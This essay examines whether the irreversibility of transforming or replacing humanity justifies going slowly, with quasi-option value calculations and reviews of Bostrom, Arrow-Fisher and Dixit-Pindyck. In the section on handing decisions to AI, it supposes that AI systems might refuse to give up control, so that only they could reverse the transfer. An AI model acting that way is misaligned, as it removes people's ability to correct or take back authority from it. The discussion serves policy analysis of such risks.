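# Irreversibility and Option Value as Reasons to Slow Humanity's Transformation

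## The case for going slowly, stated as an argument

Technology may one day change human beings so deeply that we would hardly recognise our descendants, or it may produce other beings that replace humanity. A common argument for going slowly is that nobody could undo such a change, nobody knows whether it would be good, and more time would let people learn more while they can still stop. The argument is at least as old as Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a traveller translates the treatise that long ago persuaded a country's people to destroy most of their machines.

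The fictional professor who wrote the treatise fears the speed at which machines are developing, not any machine then in existence. He supposes that conscious life has existed for some twenty million years, and machines have made enormous progress in the last thousand. He expects no matching advance in human minds and bodies, and he would put little trust in the moral sense of any machine. So he wants the machines' progress "checked while we can still check it", and he would destroy the most advanced of those in use, though he admits they are harmless. In Butler's telling, his countrymen scrapped all machinery that had been in use for 271 years or less, a figure they reached by a series of compromises, and outlawed further invention.

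It is hard to say how much of this Butler believed. The machine chapters grew out of "Darwin among the Machines", an article he published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. In his prefaces to the novel, he denied that he meant to laugh at Darwin and hinted that the chapters were aimed at another book's misuse of analogy. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo, quotes the professor's reasoning as a forerunner of its own case for caution. Koh and Sanguanmoo reject the call to destroy machines, which they attribute to pessimism about whether machines can share human values. They argue instead that we do not know whether machines can.

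That substitution changes the argument's conclusion from stopping for good to waiting. If the professor does know how the story ends, as he thinks, more information is no use to him. Someone who doesn't know has a reason to wait, but only until she has learned enough.

### The kinds of transition

Four kinds of change come up in this debate. Heritable enhancement means altering the genes of embryos, eggs or sperm so that children and their descendants differ from present people in health, intellect or temperament. Uploading means copying a brain's structure in enough detail that a computer could run it as a mind. Merger with machines means joining brains to computers so closely that part of a person's thinking happens in the device. AI successors are artificial systems that take over from humans in shaping the future, whether or not any humans survive.

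The first three are forms of transformation, in which human beings or their descendants change deeply. The last is succession, in which beings other than biological humans take humanity's place. "The transition" refers to either. The two can overlap, since a world run by uploaded people would be both.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes "AI successionists", whose ideas have gained ground in recent years. Some of them firmly oppose human suffering and destruction but are open to digital species replacing humanity as we know it.

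### Three meanings of "slow"

People who agree that the transition should go slowly may want different things. They may want a later start, slower change once the process is under way, or a process in stages, with pauses to look at the results before going on.

Suppose a change takes ten steps, one a year, and finishes in year 10 without interference. People could delay the finish to year 30 in three ways. They could wait twenty years and then take the ten steps at full speed, take one step every three years, or take five steps in five years, pause for twenty, and then take the other five. In year 15, those who waited have no change to study, while people on either of the other plans have taken five steps. Only those who paused have had ten years to watch the same five steps without adding to them. Once those who waited begin, they also have only one year between steps to notice that something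 has gone wrong.

Actual proposals tend to mix the three. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario offered as a recommendation, has the American and Chinese governments put off superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040, which is a later arrival. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group would achieve this delay by slowing the research itself, which is a lower rate. Such proposals are slow only compared with the alternative. The announcement of an interview about the plan, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes economic growth roughly doubling every year and only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

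Koh and Sanguanmoo contrast a fixed ceiling on how far a developer may ever scale up a technology with what they call an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the developer may add in each period and changes as evidence comes in. In their model, the developer may know more than the regulator, and may care too little about harm to others or gain too much from success. They prove that no other tax or limit in a broad class gives society a better worst-case result than the adaptive speed limit. They explain that restraining development now preserves the option to stop it later.

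In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth." For many settings of his model, they should move quickly until they have a system of human-level generality, then pause, often for months or a few years, before they deploy it fully. He favors a pause at that point because he expects safety research to go fastest just after researchers have the real system to study. On this view, a general slowdown could add years of delay before the system exists, when the extra time would help safety research less.

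### Expected value

All of these proposals involve comparing actions whose results are uncertain. The usual way to do this is to calculate each action's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. A bet that pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of £5.

Bostrom begins by assuming that, without superintelligence, people now alive have on average about 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives an expected 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everybody at once, the expected lifespan after a launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is 700 years at x = 50 per cent, and it exceeds 40 years for any x below about 97 per cent.

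This startling result depends heavily on the set-up. Bostrom counts only the interests of existing people, so he gives no weight to the loss of all later generations, and this first example offers only two choices, launch now or never. Suppose instead that three years of safety work would cut the risk from 50 to 25 per cent. On Bostrom's assumptions, about 93 people in 100 would live through the wait, and the expected lifespan would rise from 700 years to roughly 975. That gain comes from making the technology safer. Waiting could also bring a gain from information, because people who discovered in those three years that the risk was really 99 per cent could decline to launch at all. The argument from irreversibility for going slowly depends on this second gain.

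### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. The transition is irreversible: nobody could undo it, within a stated time, at a cost they could and would pay.
2. We are uncertain whether it would be good.
3. Time would bring information that bears on the decision.
4. Someone could and would act on that information.
5. Waiting costs less than the information is worth.

So we should slow the transition.

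The information gained by waiting is worth something only if the first four premises hold. If people could easily undo the change, they could try it and go back. If they were already sure of its value, nothing they learned would alter the decision. Waiting would also be useless if they learned nothing in the meantime, or if nobody would act on what they learned. When all four premises hold, waiting has what economists call quasi-option value, the expected gain from being able to use later information because the irreversible step has not yet been taken. Premise 5 then compares that gain with the losses from delay. A premise can also hold only partly, which makes the information worth less. If a decision to stop had only a one in ten chance of taking effect, the information would be worth about a tenth of what it would be to people who were certain they could stop.

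Premise 2 looks like the safest of the five, but it conflates uncertainty about facts, such as whether an AI system will turn on its makers, with uncertainty about values. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents the uncertainty about values with a single number, λ, between 0 and 1. Welfare at each moment is U(C) + λV(X), where C is what humans consume and X is the resources that AI agents absorb for themselves. If λ is 0, AI is only a tool, and any resources it absorbs are a loss. If λ is 1, AI systems are humanity's evolutionary descendants, and their share counts in full. Two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether the same future was a catastrophe or an inheritance. Measuring what AI can do would not settle their disagreement about λ, but moral argument might, as might evidence about whether such systems have experiences.

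Some information comes with time alone, but some comes only from using a technology or undergoing the change, which makes premise 3 harder to defend than it first appears. Bostrom models the testing of a finished AI system whose risk of causing catastrophe is unknown and could be any of seven equally likely values from 1 to 99 per cent. Researchers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, which works better than any fixed delay. The measured gain is small, which Bostrom attributes partly to the tests being infrequent and crude. But the tests can begin only when there is a system to test, so a later start would not bring this information any sooner.

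Bostrom adds that such tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to let the results change what they do. This is premise 4, which formal models often assume without comment. Koh and Sanguanmoo build it into their model by making the penalty for breaking the speed limit infinite, so the developer never breaks it. They also build in premise 1, since the level of the technology can never go down. Their theorem shows what a regulator should do if both premises hold, but it isn't evidence that they do. They leave monitoring and enforcement as open questions.

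The industrial revolution is an awkward case for this argument. It was about as hard to undo as any change people have made, and nobody in 1760 could have known how it would turn out, yet few people now wish their ancestors had held it back. A defender of slowness can reply that a gamble may be unwise even when it turns out well. A better reply, based on premise 4, is that a delay would have been of little use because no one in 1760 had the means to study what was coming, let alone stop it. Whether people today could make better use of a delay depends on institutions as much as on science.

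As for premise 5, about 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent some future deaths, so waiting means losing people who could have been saved. He compares AI development to a patient with severe heart disease deciding when to risk an operation, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. How strongly his comparison counts against delay depends on whose lives matter. If only people now living matter, a delay of decades is disastrous. If future generations matter too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction, as Bostrom himself argued in 2003.

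The conclusion also goes further than the premises. The premises support delaying the irreversible step, which people could do by starting late or by stopping between stages. They support slower change only if slow change is easier to halt or reverse than fast change, or if people learn more along the way. The table shows which sections test each part of the argument.

| Section | What it tests |
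|---|---|
| What makes a change to humanity irreversible | Premise 1 |
| Quasi-option value and how it is calculated | Premise 5: how much the information is worth |
| What waiting teaches and what only trying teaches | Premise 3 |
| Precaution when both acting and waiting can do permanent harm | Premise 2, where nobody can supply probabilities, and premise 5, where delay does lasting damage of its own |
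| Keeping later correction possible, and who would do the correcting | Premise 4 |
| Whether a slow change is easier to reverse than a fast one | Premise 1 again, and the step from the premises to a lower rate |
| When the transition cannot be stopped or undone | What is left if premises 1 and 4 do not hold together |
| What the option-value case for slowness supports | The conclusion |

A defender of slowness need not rely only on these five premises. Koh and Sanguanmoo, for instance, point out that a slower pace gives people time to build institutions and safeguards, which helps even if no one can turn back.

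## What makes a change to humanity irreversible

Premise 1 of the argument for going slowly is that nobody could undo the transition. In one sense, every choice is irreversible, because time runs one way. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) gives the example of a man who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working and can never get those hours back. If "irreversible" meant only this, premise 1 would be true of any choice, including the choice to play tennis.

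A definition can just as easily be so narrow that nothing counts as irreversible, since people with unlimited time, energy and money might in principle undo the effects of any change. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, look for a definition that avoids both this result and the opposite one.

In *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007), the philosopher Neil Manson distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks whether each only describes a change or also evaluates it. The thermodynamic sense is of little use here, because no real large-scale process is completely reversible. The medical and economic senses are narrower, because each concerns a particular thing that somebody would like restored. A doctor who calls nerve damage irreversible means that no treatment will give the patient back the use of her hand, and an economist who calls an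 investment irreversible means that the investor cannot get the money back.

Writers often call a change irreversible without defining the term. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues reviewed 91 scientific articles in which irreversibility, reversibility or both played a key part, and found that about three-quarters gave no definition (*The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, 2025).

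### What, who, how long and at what cost

Anyone who calls a change irreversible should be able to say what people would be restoring, who would do it, how long they would have and what they would have to give up.

If a guest breaks a wine glass, another from the same set can replace it at the table, but it won't be the glass that the host's grandmother left her. Verbruggen (2013) argues in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* that whether a thing has a substitute depends on how much weight people give to its strict identity and how much to its function. Similarly, restoring humanity could mean restoring the kind, so that biological humans again live recognisably human lives, or restoring the individuals, so that the same particular people are back.

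Pols and Romijn argue that whether a change is irreversible depends on who would have to reverse it. A citizen cannot repeal a new law, but the government can. When Tanzania leased land to foreign investors for 99 years, the country could expect to outlast the leases, but the farmers who had worked the land could not. Pols and Romijn call a change universally irreversible if all of humanity together could not reverse it. Succession by AI would add a party outside humanity. If only the AI systems could restore human rule, the change would be irreversible for humans but not for the AI systems.

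The time allowed for recovery matters because some things recover very slowly. Global Tipping Points' *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023) describes ice sheet loss as technically reversible. But Greenland's lost ice would take far longer to re-form than it is taking to melt, and would re-form only if temperatures fell below their pre-industrial level.

A badly chosen limit on recovery time can also make slow changes count as more reversible by definition. Buhr and colleagues quote two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel's fifth assessment report called a change irreversible if natural recovery would take substantially longer than the change itself had taken. By that rule, a change that takes twenty years to undo is irreversible if it happened in one year but not if it happened over fifty. The sixth report instead compares recovery time with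 a "time scale of interest", and an argument about slowness needs a fixed limit of this sort.

The choice of time limit is partly a moral question. Two influential climate studies in the review distinguish a political horizon of less than 100 years from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. Pols and Romijn use the lifetime of the affected party, which works for a farmer but poorly for a transition that might lengthen lives. A change that took 200 years to undo would outlast everyone now living, but not someone with the 1,400-year life expectancy in Bostrom's example.

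Once we consider cost, irreversibility becomes a matter of degree. Sunstein suggests that we should often ask what reversal would cost, since people can restore even a lost forest if they spend enough. The definition has to cover whether people would pay as well as whether they could, because willingness matters as much as ability. A complete claim might be that no government or group of parents could and would remove a certain genetic edit from the population within 100 years for less than 1 per cent of a year's economic output. Researchers could investigate that claim and might find it false.

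An irreversible change need not be a bad one. Education is irreversible, and so is the loss of a wisdom tooth.

### Lost options and losses without a substitute

Sunstein finds two separate worries behind environmentalists' use of the word "irreversible". One, from economics, is the loss of option value. People who expect to learn more later will pay something now to keep a choice open, as a couple unsure whether they want another child might go to some trouble to preserve the possibility. The other, from environmental ethics, is the loss of something that has no substitute. People who mourn an extinct species of tiger don't value the tigers the way they value money, and no payment would replace them. Sunstein doesn't mean that such things are infinitely valuable, since people who love their friends still limit what they will spend to visit them.

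Losing options and losing something irreplaceable can occur separately. A company that spends its budget on an advertising campaign has given up the option of waiting but has lost nothing unique. When an old woman dies, nobody can replace her, though humanity can still do almost everything it could do before. Concern for options supports giving something up to stay flexible, and Sunstein bases a precautionary principle for irreversible harm on this reasoning. Concern for irreplaceable things supports a certain way of thinking about what people stand to lose, but no particular policy.

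The difference matters for the argument about slowness. Suppose people knew for certain that merging with machines would make their descendants happier. Waiting would then have no quasi-option value. They might still grieve for unaugmented human life, which would have no substitute. That grief would be a reason to refuse the change or to let some people live without it, but not much of a reason to postpone it, because a delay would only put off the same loss.

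Uncertainty about values connects the two worries. In *Irreversible Losses*, Spiekermann (2019) asks why we care more about losing the Great Barrier Reef than about filling in a local pond, which may be just as irreversible. The answer depends on what future generations will value, and we do not know what they will think a good life is. Spiekermann takes this ignorance as a reason to avoid irreversible loss, because such loss removes options that later people might have valued. In a later chapter, *Irreversible loss*, Spiekermann (2022) adds that people have reason to care about preserving some goods beyond their own lives, and may owe it to future generations to do so. These two reasons could hold even for someone who expected to learn nothing more.

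### Four obstacles to reversal

An obstacle to reversing a change is physical when what people want back no longer exists and too little information survives to rebuild it. It is practical when people know roughly how to reverse the change but could not afford to. Practical obstacles can shrink as technology improves.

A political obstacle arises when enough people would support a reversal but cannot act together. Suppose a hundred countries allow an enhancement that makes workers 10 per cent more productive, though all of them would prefer a world without it. Any country that gave it up alone would fall behind the other ninety-nine, so all of them keep it. Pols and Romijn call a change universally irreversible if it would last "even if all of humanity were to attempt" to reverse it. This test misses the political obstacle because it assumes that everyone cooperates.

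Finally, an obstacle is motivational when the people who could reverse the change do not want to. Sunstein discusses a 1989 case about whether courts should halt projects that officials approved without properly studying the environmental effects. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that letting such projects proceed is a real danger because people may have a deep-rooted instinct not to tear down what they have built. Officials who learn that a finished road was a mistake can still demolish it, but they are less likely to reverse course than if the work had just begun.

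An archive can guard against a physical obstacle, cheaper technology against a practical one, and a treaty against a political one. It is much less clear what, if anything, anyone should do about a motivational obstacle.

### When nobody wants to go back

Suppose that a century after some transformation, anyone can easily return to the old human form, but hardly anyone does. The optimistic view is that the change has succeeded, because people who have lived with it know more about it than those who only imagined it, and they have chosen to keep it. Hardly anyone who can read wishes to be illiterate, and we don't regard literacy as a trap. Most societies that abolished slavery have lost the wish to restore it, and we count that loss as part of the achievement. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston, whom Buhr and colleagues quote, argued that we should not disturb an ecosystem in a way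 that prevents us from putting it back "if we later wish". Applied to humanity, his rule gives no grounds for complaint to people who can go back but don't wish to.

On the pessimistic view, a transformation, unlike learning to read, may alter the faculties people would use to judge it. An enhancement that made everyone content with whatever they had would also make them content with the enhancement. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people's wants have shrunk to fit their circumstances, as when Aesop's fox decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. If a change could produce its own approval in this way, we could not use that approval to judge whether people had lost something important.

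Part of this disagreement is about evidence, and we can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much people's contentment should count. Suppose we initially give the change a 50 per cent chance of being good, and that people would be content after 95 per cent of good changes and 30 per cent of bad ones. If we learn that they are content, we should raise the probability that the change was good to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.30), or 76 per cent. But if the change guarantees contentment whether it is good or bad, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

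People's wish to stay changed is good evidence that a change was beneficial when the change has not altered their judgment, and when those who dislike it can leave and sometimes do. It is weak evidence when nobody could leave, since people with no way out have a reason to accept their situation however bad it is. The same doubt applies to people today, who have never had an alternative to human nature as it is and may have grown attached to it for that reason.

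Keeping a change reversible may also be of little value if later generations have no wish to reverse it. People today rely on their descendants to recognise a bad outcome and undo it, but the change may remove the standards by which the outcome looks bad.

### The point of no return

The point of no return is the last moment at which a decision to halt or reverse the transition would still take effect. It usually comes before the change is complete, because people need time to carry out a decision. If a change will become irreversible in year 10 and a government needs two years to enforce a halt, the point of no return is year 8. If the government also needs a year to decide, evidence that arrives after year 7 is too late. American courts apply similar reasoning to public works. Sunstein reports that they have insisted that agencies study a project's environmental effects before making commitments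 they cannot take back.

The four obstacles can arise at different times. By year 4, businesses might depend on the change so heavily that no government dares to reverse it alone. Most voters might favour it by year 6, and engineers might be unable to dismantle it after year 10. The point of no return would then be year 4, unless governments manage to act together.

People may not notice when they pass the point after which they can no longer halt. Buhr and colleagues quote Rosier and other glacier researchers, who explain that without prior knowledge of a system, scientists generally cannot tell whether it has crossed a tipping point unless they reverse the pressure on it and see whether it recovers. Likewise, a society might have to try halting its transformation for a while to find out whether it still can. Gradual lock-in is harder to date because the chance that a halt would succeed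 may shrink a little each year.

### Five hard cases

Suppose that humans die out, leaving thousands of complete genomes in storage, and that AI systems survive them. The individuals are gone for good, because a genome does not contain a person's memories or character. Restoring the species might still be possible. Buhr and colleagues use de-extinction, the attempt to recreate lost species, to illustrate that irreversibility can depend, at least in theory, on human motivation and technology. But in this case no humans would be left to want or attempt the restoration, so machines would have to grow the embryos and raise the children without any human adults. The children would know their ancestors' customs only from records.

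The philosopher Bryan Norton, whose work Pols and Romijn discuss, argues that we should aim for the long-term survival of cultural communities, not of humans as such. By that standard, the archive would preserve the wrong thing. It would also leave humans' successors to decide alone whether humans should exist.

In destructive uploading, the scan destroys the brain. If the upload is the same person, no individual has died, and the obstacle to going back is the enormous practical one of building a new body and brain to match the stored structure. If the upload is only a copy, the original person died during the scan, and a new body would house a copy of a copy. The upload would remember being the original in either case, so its testimony could not settle the question. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) includes among irreparable losses those for which any remedy is not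 enough, "or perhaps outsiders can never know if it is", a category that may include destructive uploading.

The human species survives destructive uploading as long as some people stay biological. If everyone uploads, someone would have to grow new humans from stored genomes to bring the species back. Those humans would have better prospects than any grown after an extinction, because the uploads would remember human life and could teach the children human languages.

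Preserving the biological brain helps, but how much depends on how it is preserved. If the scan leaves the brain alive and unharmed, the original person goes on living, and a second individual now remembers the same past. If technicians preserve the brain with chemicals or cold, nobody yet knows how to revive it. But the physical record survives, so reversing the change, which might otherwise have been physically impossible, becomes a practical problem of unknown difficulty.

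After a century of new experience, the upload may also have little wish to wake a rival from the stored brain who remembers none of it. The person whose brain is stored cannot ask to be revived. Even a successful revival would restore him only as he was on the day of the scan. If reviving him required ending the upload, it would mean destroying another person.

A heritable genetic edit would be hard to undo once millions of people carried it. Biologists could in principle edit it back, but often choosing an embryo without it would be enough. A woman with one edited copy of a gene passes it on to about half of her embryos, so a clinic could end the edit in her line by selecting one of the others. But suppose a million people each had two edited copies, and each had two children with an unedited partner. All two million children would carry one copy, and if they did the same, about two million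 of their own children would carry it too. To remove the edit, millions of prospective parents would have to use a clinic. Those who regarded the edit as a benefit would refuse, and a government that compelled them would be practising eugenics.

Restoring humankind in this way would also not help people who had already lived with a harmful edit. A pause can therefore make sense even when later generations could reverse the change. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births of gene-edited children in 2018. In 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for an international moratorium on creating such children, and suggested that it might last five years. In May 2025, two professional societies and an industry group for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

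When decisions are transferred to AI, people can lose the option of taking them back, even if every individual and humankind itself survive. Governments and companies that leave budgets, research and policing to AI systems could take the work back in the early years if they accepted doing it worse. A generation later, few people would have the skills, any country that tried alone would be at a disadvantage, and many citizens might like the AI systems' results. The systems might also refuse to give up control, in which case only they could reverse the transfer.

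Pols and Romijn observe that irreversible harms often leave a community less able to recover from further harm. Handing over decisions is an extreme case, because people would give up the power to reverse any other change, including a genetic edit they could otherwise have bred out in two generations.

Some people might want an irreversible commitment. Sunstein points out that flexibility is not always desirable, and that societies adopt constitutions partly to bind themselves. A society that distrusted its future judgment might ask AI systems to hold it permanently to a promise never to build a certain weapon. If the promise turned out to be a mistake, the people bound by it could not release themselves.

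## Quasi-option value and how it is calculated

When people cannot undo a change, they may do better to wait even if the change looks worthwhile on average. Economists worked this out in the 1970s while studying plans to develop wild land. Such a plan passes a conventional cost-benefit analysis if the average benefit of development exceeds the average cost, including the lost value of the wilderness.

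Replacing uncertain benefits with their averages leaves out the value of being able to decide after learning more. Suppose a forest will probably turn out to be ordinary but may contain a plant of great medical value, and botanists will know which in ten years. A planner who waits can clear the forest if it is ordinary and keep it if it isn't, but clearing it now gives up that choice. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty can therefore reduce the net benefits of an activity with environmental costs, and that efficient policy will then generally restrict the activity to some extent. The economist Claude Henry described a similar "irreversibility effect" in the same year. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) admitted that generations of analysts, himself included,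 had simply replaced uncertain benefits with averages.

Arrow and Fisher wrote that an irreversible action may still be worth taking. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quoted that statement in reply to a critic who read Arrow and Fisher as making too strong a case for preservation. Irreversibility lowers the action's benefits, and the planner then weighs them against the costs as usual.

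### The two-period model

The economist Michael Hanemann devised a notation for the argument, which he and Fisher use in *Option Value* (1989). A planner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a tract of wild land, and development can't be undone. Her choice in the first period is d₁, which equals 1 if she develops the land and 0 if she leaves it alone. Her choice in the second period is d₂, defined the same way.

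The planner knows the first-period benefits, B₁(d₁). The second-period benefits, B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ), depend on whether the land has been developed by then and on θ, a fact she does not yet know, such as the value of the plants growing there. Fisher and Hanemann assume that research will reveal θ whether or not she develops the land, which rules out information that only development could bring. They compare three situations, using E for expected value and max for the larger of two numbers.

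1. If the planner develops now, she has no later choice, so learning θ cannot help her. Her expected total is V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].
2. If she waits but learns nothing, she must eventually choose by comparing averages. Her expected total is V∗(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.
3. If she waits and learns θ, she can choose whatever is better in the case that has actually arisen. Her expected total is V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

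Quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes to a planner who has waited: V̂(0) − V∗(0).

The two formulas for waiting differ only in the order of E and max. Without learning, the planner averages over the possible values of θ and then chooses. With learning, she chooses separately for each value, and the formula then averages the resulting payoffs. Quasi-option value cannot be negative, because a planner who knows θ can ignore it and do what she would have done without it.

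Quasi-option value does not require the planner to be risk-averse. A person is risk-averse if she prefers a certain £50 to a coin toss that pays £100 or nothing. A planner who is indifferent between the two, or who prefers the coin toss, still gains from learning θ before she decides, because she can then avoid the bad result.

Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the size of the effect with a partly hypothetical case. In the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, botanists found a wild relative of corn that grows back every year, and breeders might use it to produce a perennial crop. Fisher and Hanemann assume a 25 per cent chance that preserving the area brings any benefit from such a crop, and a benefit of at most $6.82 billion a year. In the second period, preservation is then worth an average of $0.763 billion and development an average of $3.111 billion.

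An analyst who relied on these averages would develop the land at once if doing so brought any extra benefit in the first period. A planner who expected to learn more would develop it at once only if that benefit exceeded the quasi-option value of $0.328 billion. This value is about a tenth of what development is expected to yield later, so it would stop only a marginal project.

### A worked example

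The same method applies to the transition, here with invented numbers. Remaining as we are is worth 0. Making the transition now is worth 10 in the first period. In the second period, the transition is worth 100 if it turns out to be good, which has a probability of 0.6, and −120 if it turns out to be bad. People who wait until the second period miss the 10 but face the same two outcomes.

Going now is worth 10 + (0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 120) = 22. People who wait and learn nothing will still go in the second period, because going is then worth 60 − 48 = 12 and not going is worth 0. If they instead learn for certain whether the transition is good or bad, they will go only if it is good, so waiting is worth (0.6 × 100) + (0.4 × 0) = 60.

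Quasi-option value is therefore 60 − 12 = 48. The net gain from postponing is smaller, at 60 − 22 = 38, because people who wait give up the 10. In a conventional analysis, going now would have a positive value of 22 and would therefore be recommended. That would be correct if nobody learned anything, since waiting would then only reduce the value from 22 to 12.

The 48 is the 40 per cent chance of a bad transition multiplied by the loss of 120. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, interprets the corresponding quantity in a wilderness model as the expected loss in cases where the planner would reverse her decision if she could. The 48 does not depend on the value of a good transition, so a larger payoff is not in itself a reason to hurry. If a good transition paid 1,000 instead of 100, going now would be worth 562 and waiting 600, and the gap would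 still be 38.

A large prize becomes a reason not to wait if delay destroys part of it, for example because many of the people who might have enjoyed it die first. With a prize of 100, waiting remains the better choice until delay destroys about 63 per cent of it. With a prize of 1,000, the limit is about 6 per cent. So people who expect an enormous benefit from the transition can be much less willing to wait than others, even if they all agree about the risk.

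Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives an example with discounting. A project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal probability, so starting now has an expected value of 1. Waiting to learn the return before deciding has an expected value of 1.5 before discounting. The planner should therefore wait only if she values a benefit in the second period at more than two-thirds of the same benefit now.

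How likely a bad transition must be to justify waiting depends on what people give up by waiting. In the base example, they give up 10 by waiting but save 120 if the transition is bad, so waiting is better when the probability of a bad transition exceeds 10 ÷ 120, or about 8 per cent. People who are 95 per cent sure of a good transition should go now, because going now has an expected value of 99, compared with 95 for waiting.

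The model can also be used to calculate how hard a change must be to undo before waiting makes sense. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describes one way of measuring flexibility, by the other positions people could reach from their present one at a given cost. Suppose that people who have made a bad transition find out at the start of the second period and can reverse it at once for a cost of 30. Going now is then worth 10 + 60 − (0.4 × 30) = 58, slightly less than waiting. If reversal costs 20, going now is worth 62, and people should try the transition and go back if necessary. Waiting can therefore make sense even when reversal is possible, and in this example it does once reversal costs more than 25, about a fifth of the damage it would prevent.

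All these calculations treat the transition as a single yes-or-no decision, but people could enhance themselves a little, or hand over only some decisions to machines. Graham-Tomasi's 1985 paper models a planner who can develop any fraction of a wilderness, with each extra acre adding less benefit than the last. If she expects to learn the truth before the second period, she never develops more in the first period than she would otherwise, and she develops less if she might later regret it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warns that some results from the yes-or-no model need modification when planners can choose among many levels of development. The model supports taking a smaller first step more strongly than it supports any particular size of step.

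### Weisbrod's option value

Economists use "option value" in several senses. The oldest comes from Weisbrod's *Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods* (1964), which concerns services such as national parks, hospitals and urban transit. Many people rarely use these services and cannot say when they will need them, but would pay something to keep them available. If a park closes because ticket sales don't cover its costs, those people lose a benefit that ticket sales didn't measure.

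Suppose a woman has an even chance of wanting to visit a park next year, and a visit would be worth £20 to her. On average, the park is worth £10 to her. If she would pay £12 now to be sure of access, Weisbrod's option value is the extra £2. She would pay it because she dislikes risk, even if she expected to learn nothing before next year.

Bishop (1982), in *Option value*, argues that this kind of option value may be positive, negative or zero for a risk-averse person. If the woman visits parks only in years when she has plenty of money, paying in advance would hurt her most in the years when she is poor and doesn't visit, so she might pay less than £10. Quasi-option value doesn't have this ambiguity, because it comes from learning and doesn't depend on risk aversion.

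### The value of information and the Dixit-Pindyck value

Quasi-option value is closer to what decision theorists call the value of information, but Fisher and Hanemann (1989) explain that the two differ. Quasi-option value measures how much a planner gains from learning something, given that she waits. The value of information measures how much she gains from the prospect of learning when she can choose the best first step both with and without it. In the base example, she waits and gets 60 if she expects to learn, but goes ahead now and gets 22 if she doesn't. The value of information is therefore 38, while quasi-option value is 48.

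Business economists developed another measure by treating an investment as a financial option, the right to buy something later at a fixed price. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) imagines a firm that can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $100 this year, and from next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now is worth $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. Pindyck values the flexibility at the difference, $86. He writes that a firm "kills" its option when it invests, and should count the lost value as part of the investment's cost.

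Avinash Dixit and Pindyck developed this approach in a 1994 book. Their option value is the most that someone can get if they can act now or wait and learn, minus the most they can get if they must act now or never. Fisher argued in 1997 that this was equivalent to quasi-option value, but Mensink and Requate (2003) found flaws in his proof in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*. For Pindyck's factory, waiting without learning is worth about $273, so quasi-option value is about $114, while the Dixit-Pindyck option value is $86.

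Traeger distinguishes quasi-option value, which is the value of learning to someone who postpones, from the Dixit-Pindyck value, which is the value of postponing to someone who will learn. He links them with the "simple option value", the value of being able to act later without learning anything more, which is 12 in the base example. His rule is that people should go now only if the value of going now, compared with never going, exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. Here 22 is less than 48 + 12, so they should wait. The Dixit-Pindyck value is 48 + 12 − 22 = 38, which is positive, so waiting is again better.

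The measures separate when the first-period payoff changes and everything else stays the same.

| | Payoff of 10 | Payoff of 60 | Payoff of −30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going now | 22 | 72 | −18 |
| Waiting without learning | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Waiting with full learning | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Quasi-option value | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Value of information | 38 | 0 | 48 |
| Dixit-Pindyck value | 38 | 0 | 60 |
| Better choice | Wait | Go now | Wait |

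Quasi-option value is 48 throughout, even when the first-period payoff is 60 and people should act immediately. A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify a delay. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) recommends the Dixit-Pindyck value for practical decisions partly because, unlike quasi-option value, it falls as the benefits of immediate action rise.

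For an argument about slowness, though, it helps to know the source of the gain from waiting. A payoff of −30 might represent a technology that is still crude and would hurt its first users. The Dixit-Pindyck value is then 60, but 12 of that comes from starting when the technology is better, and people would gain it even if they learned nothing about whether the transition was good. The remaining 48 depends on learning.

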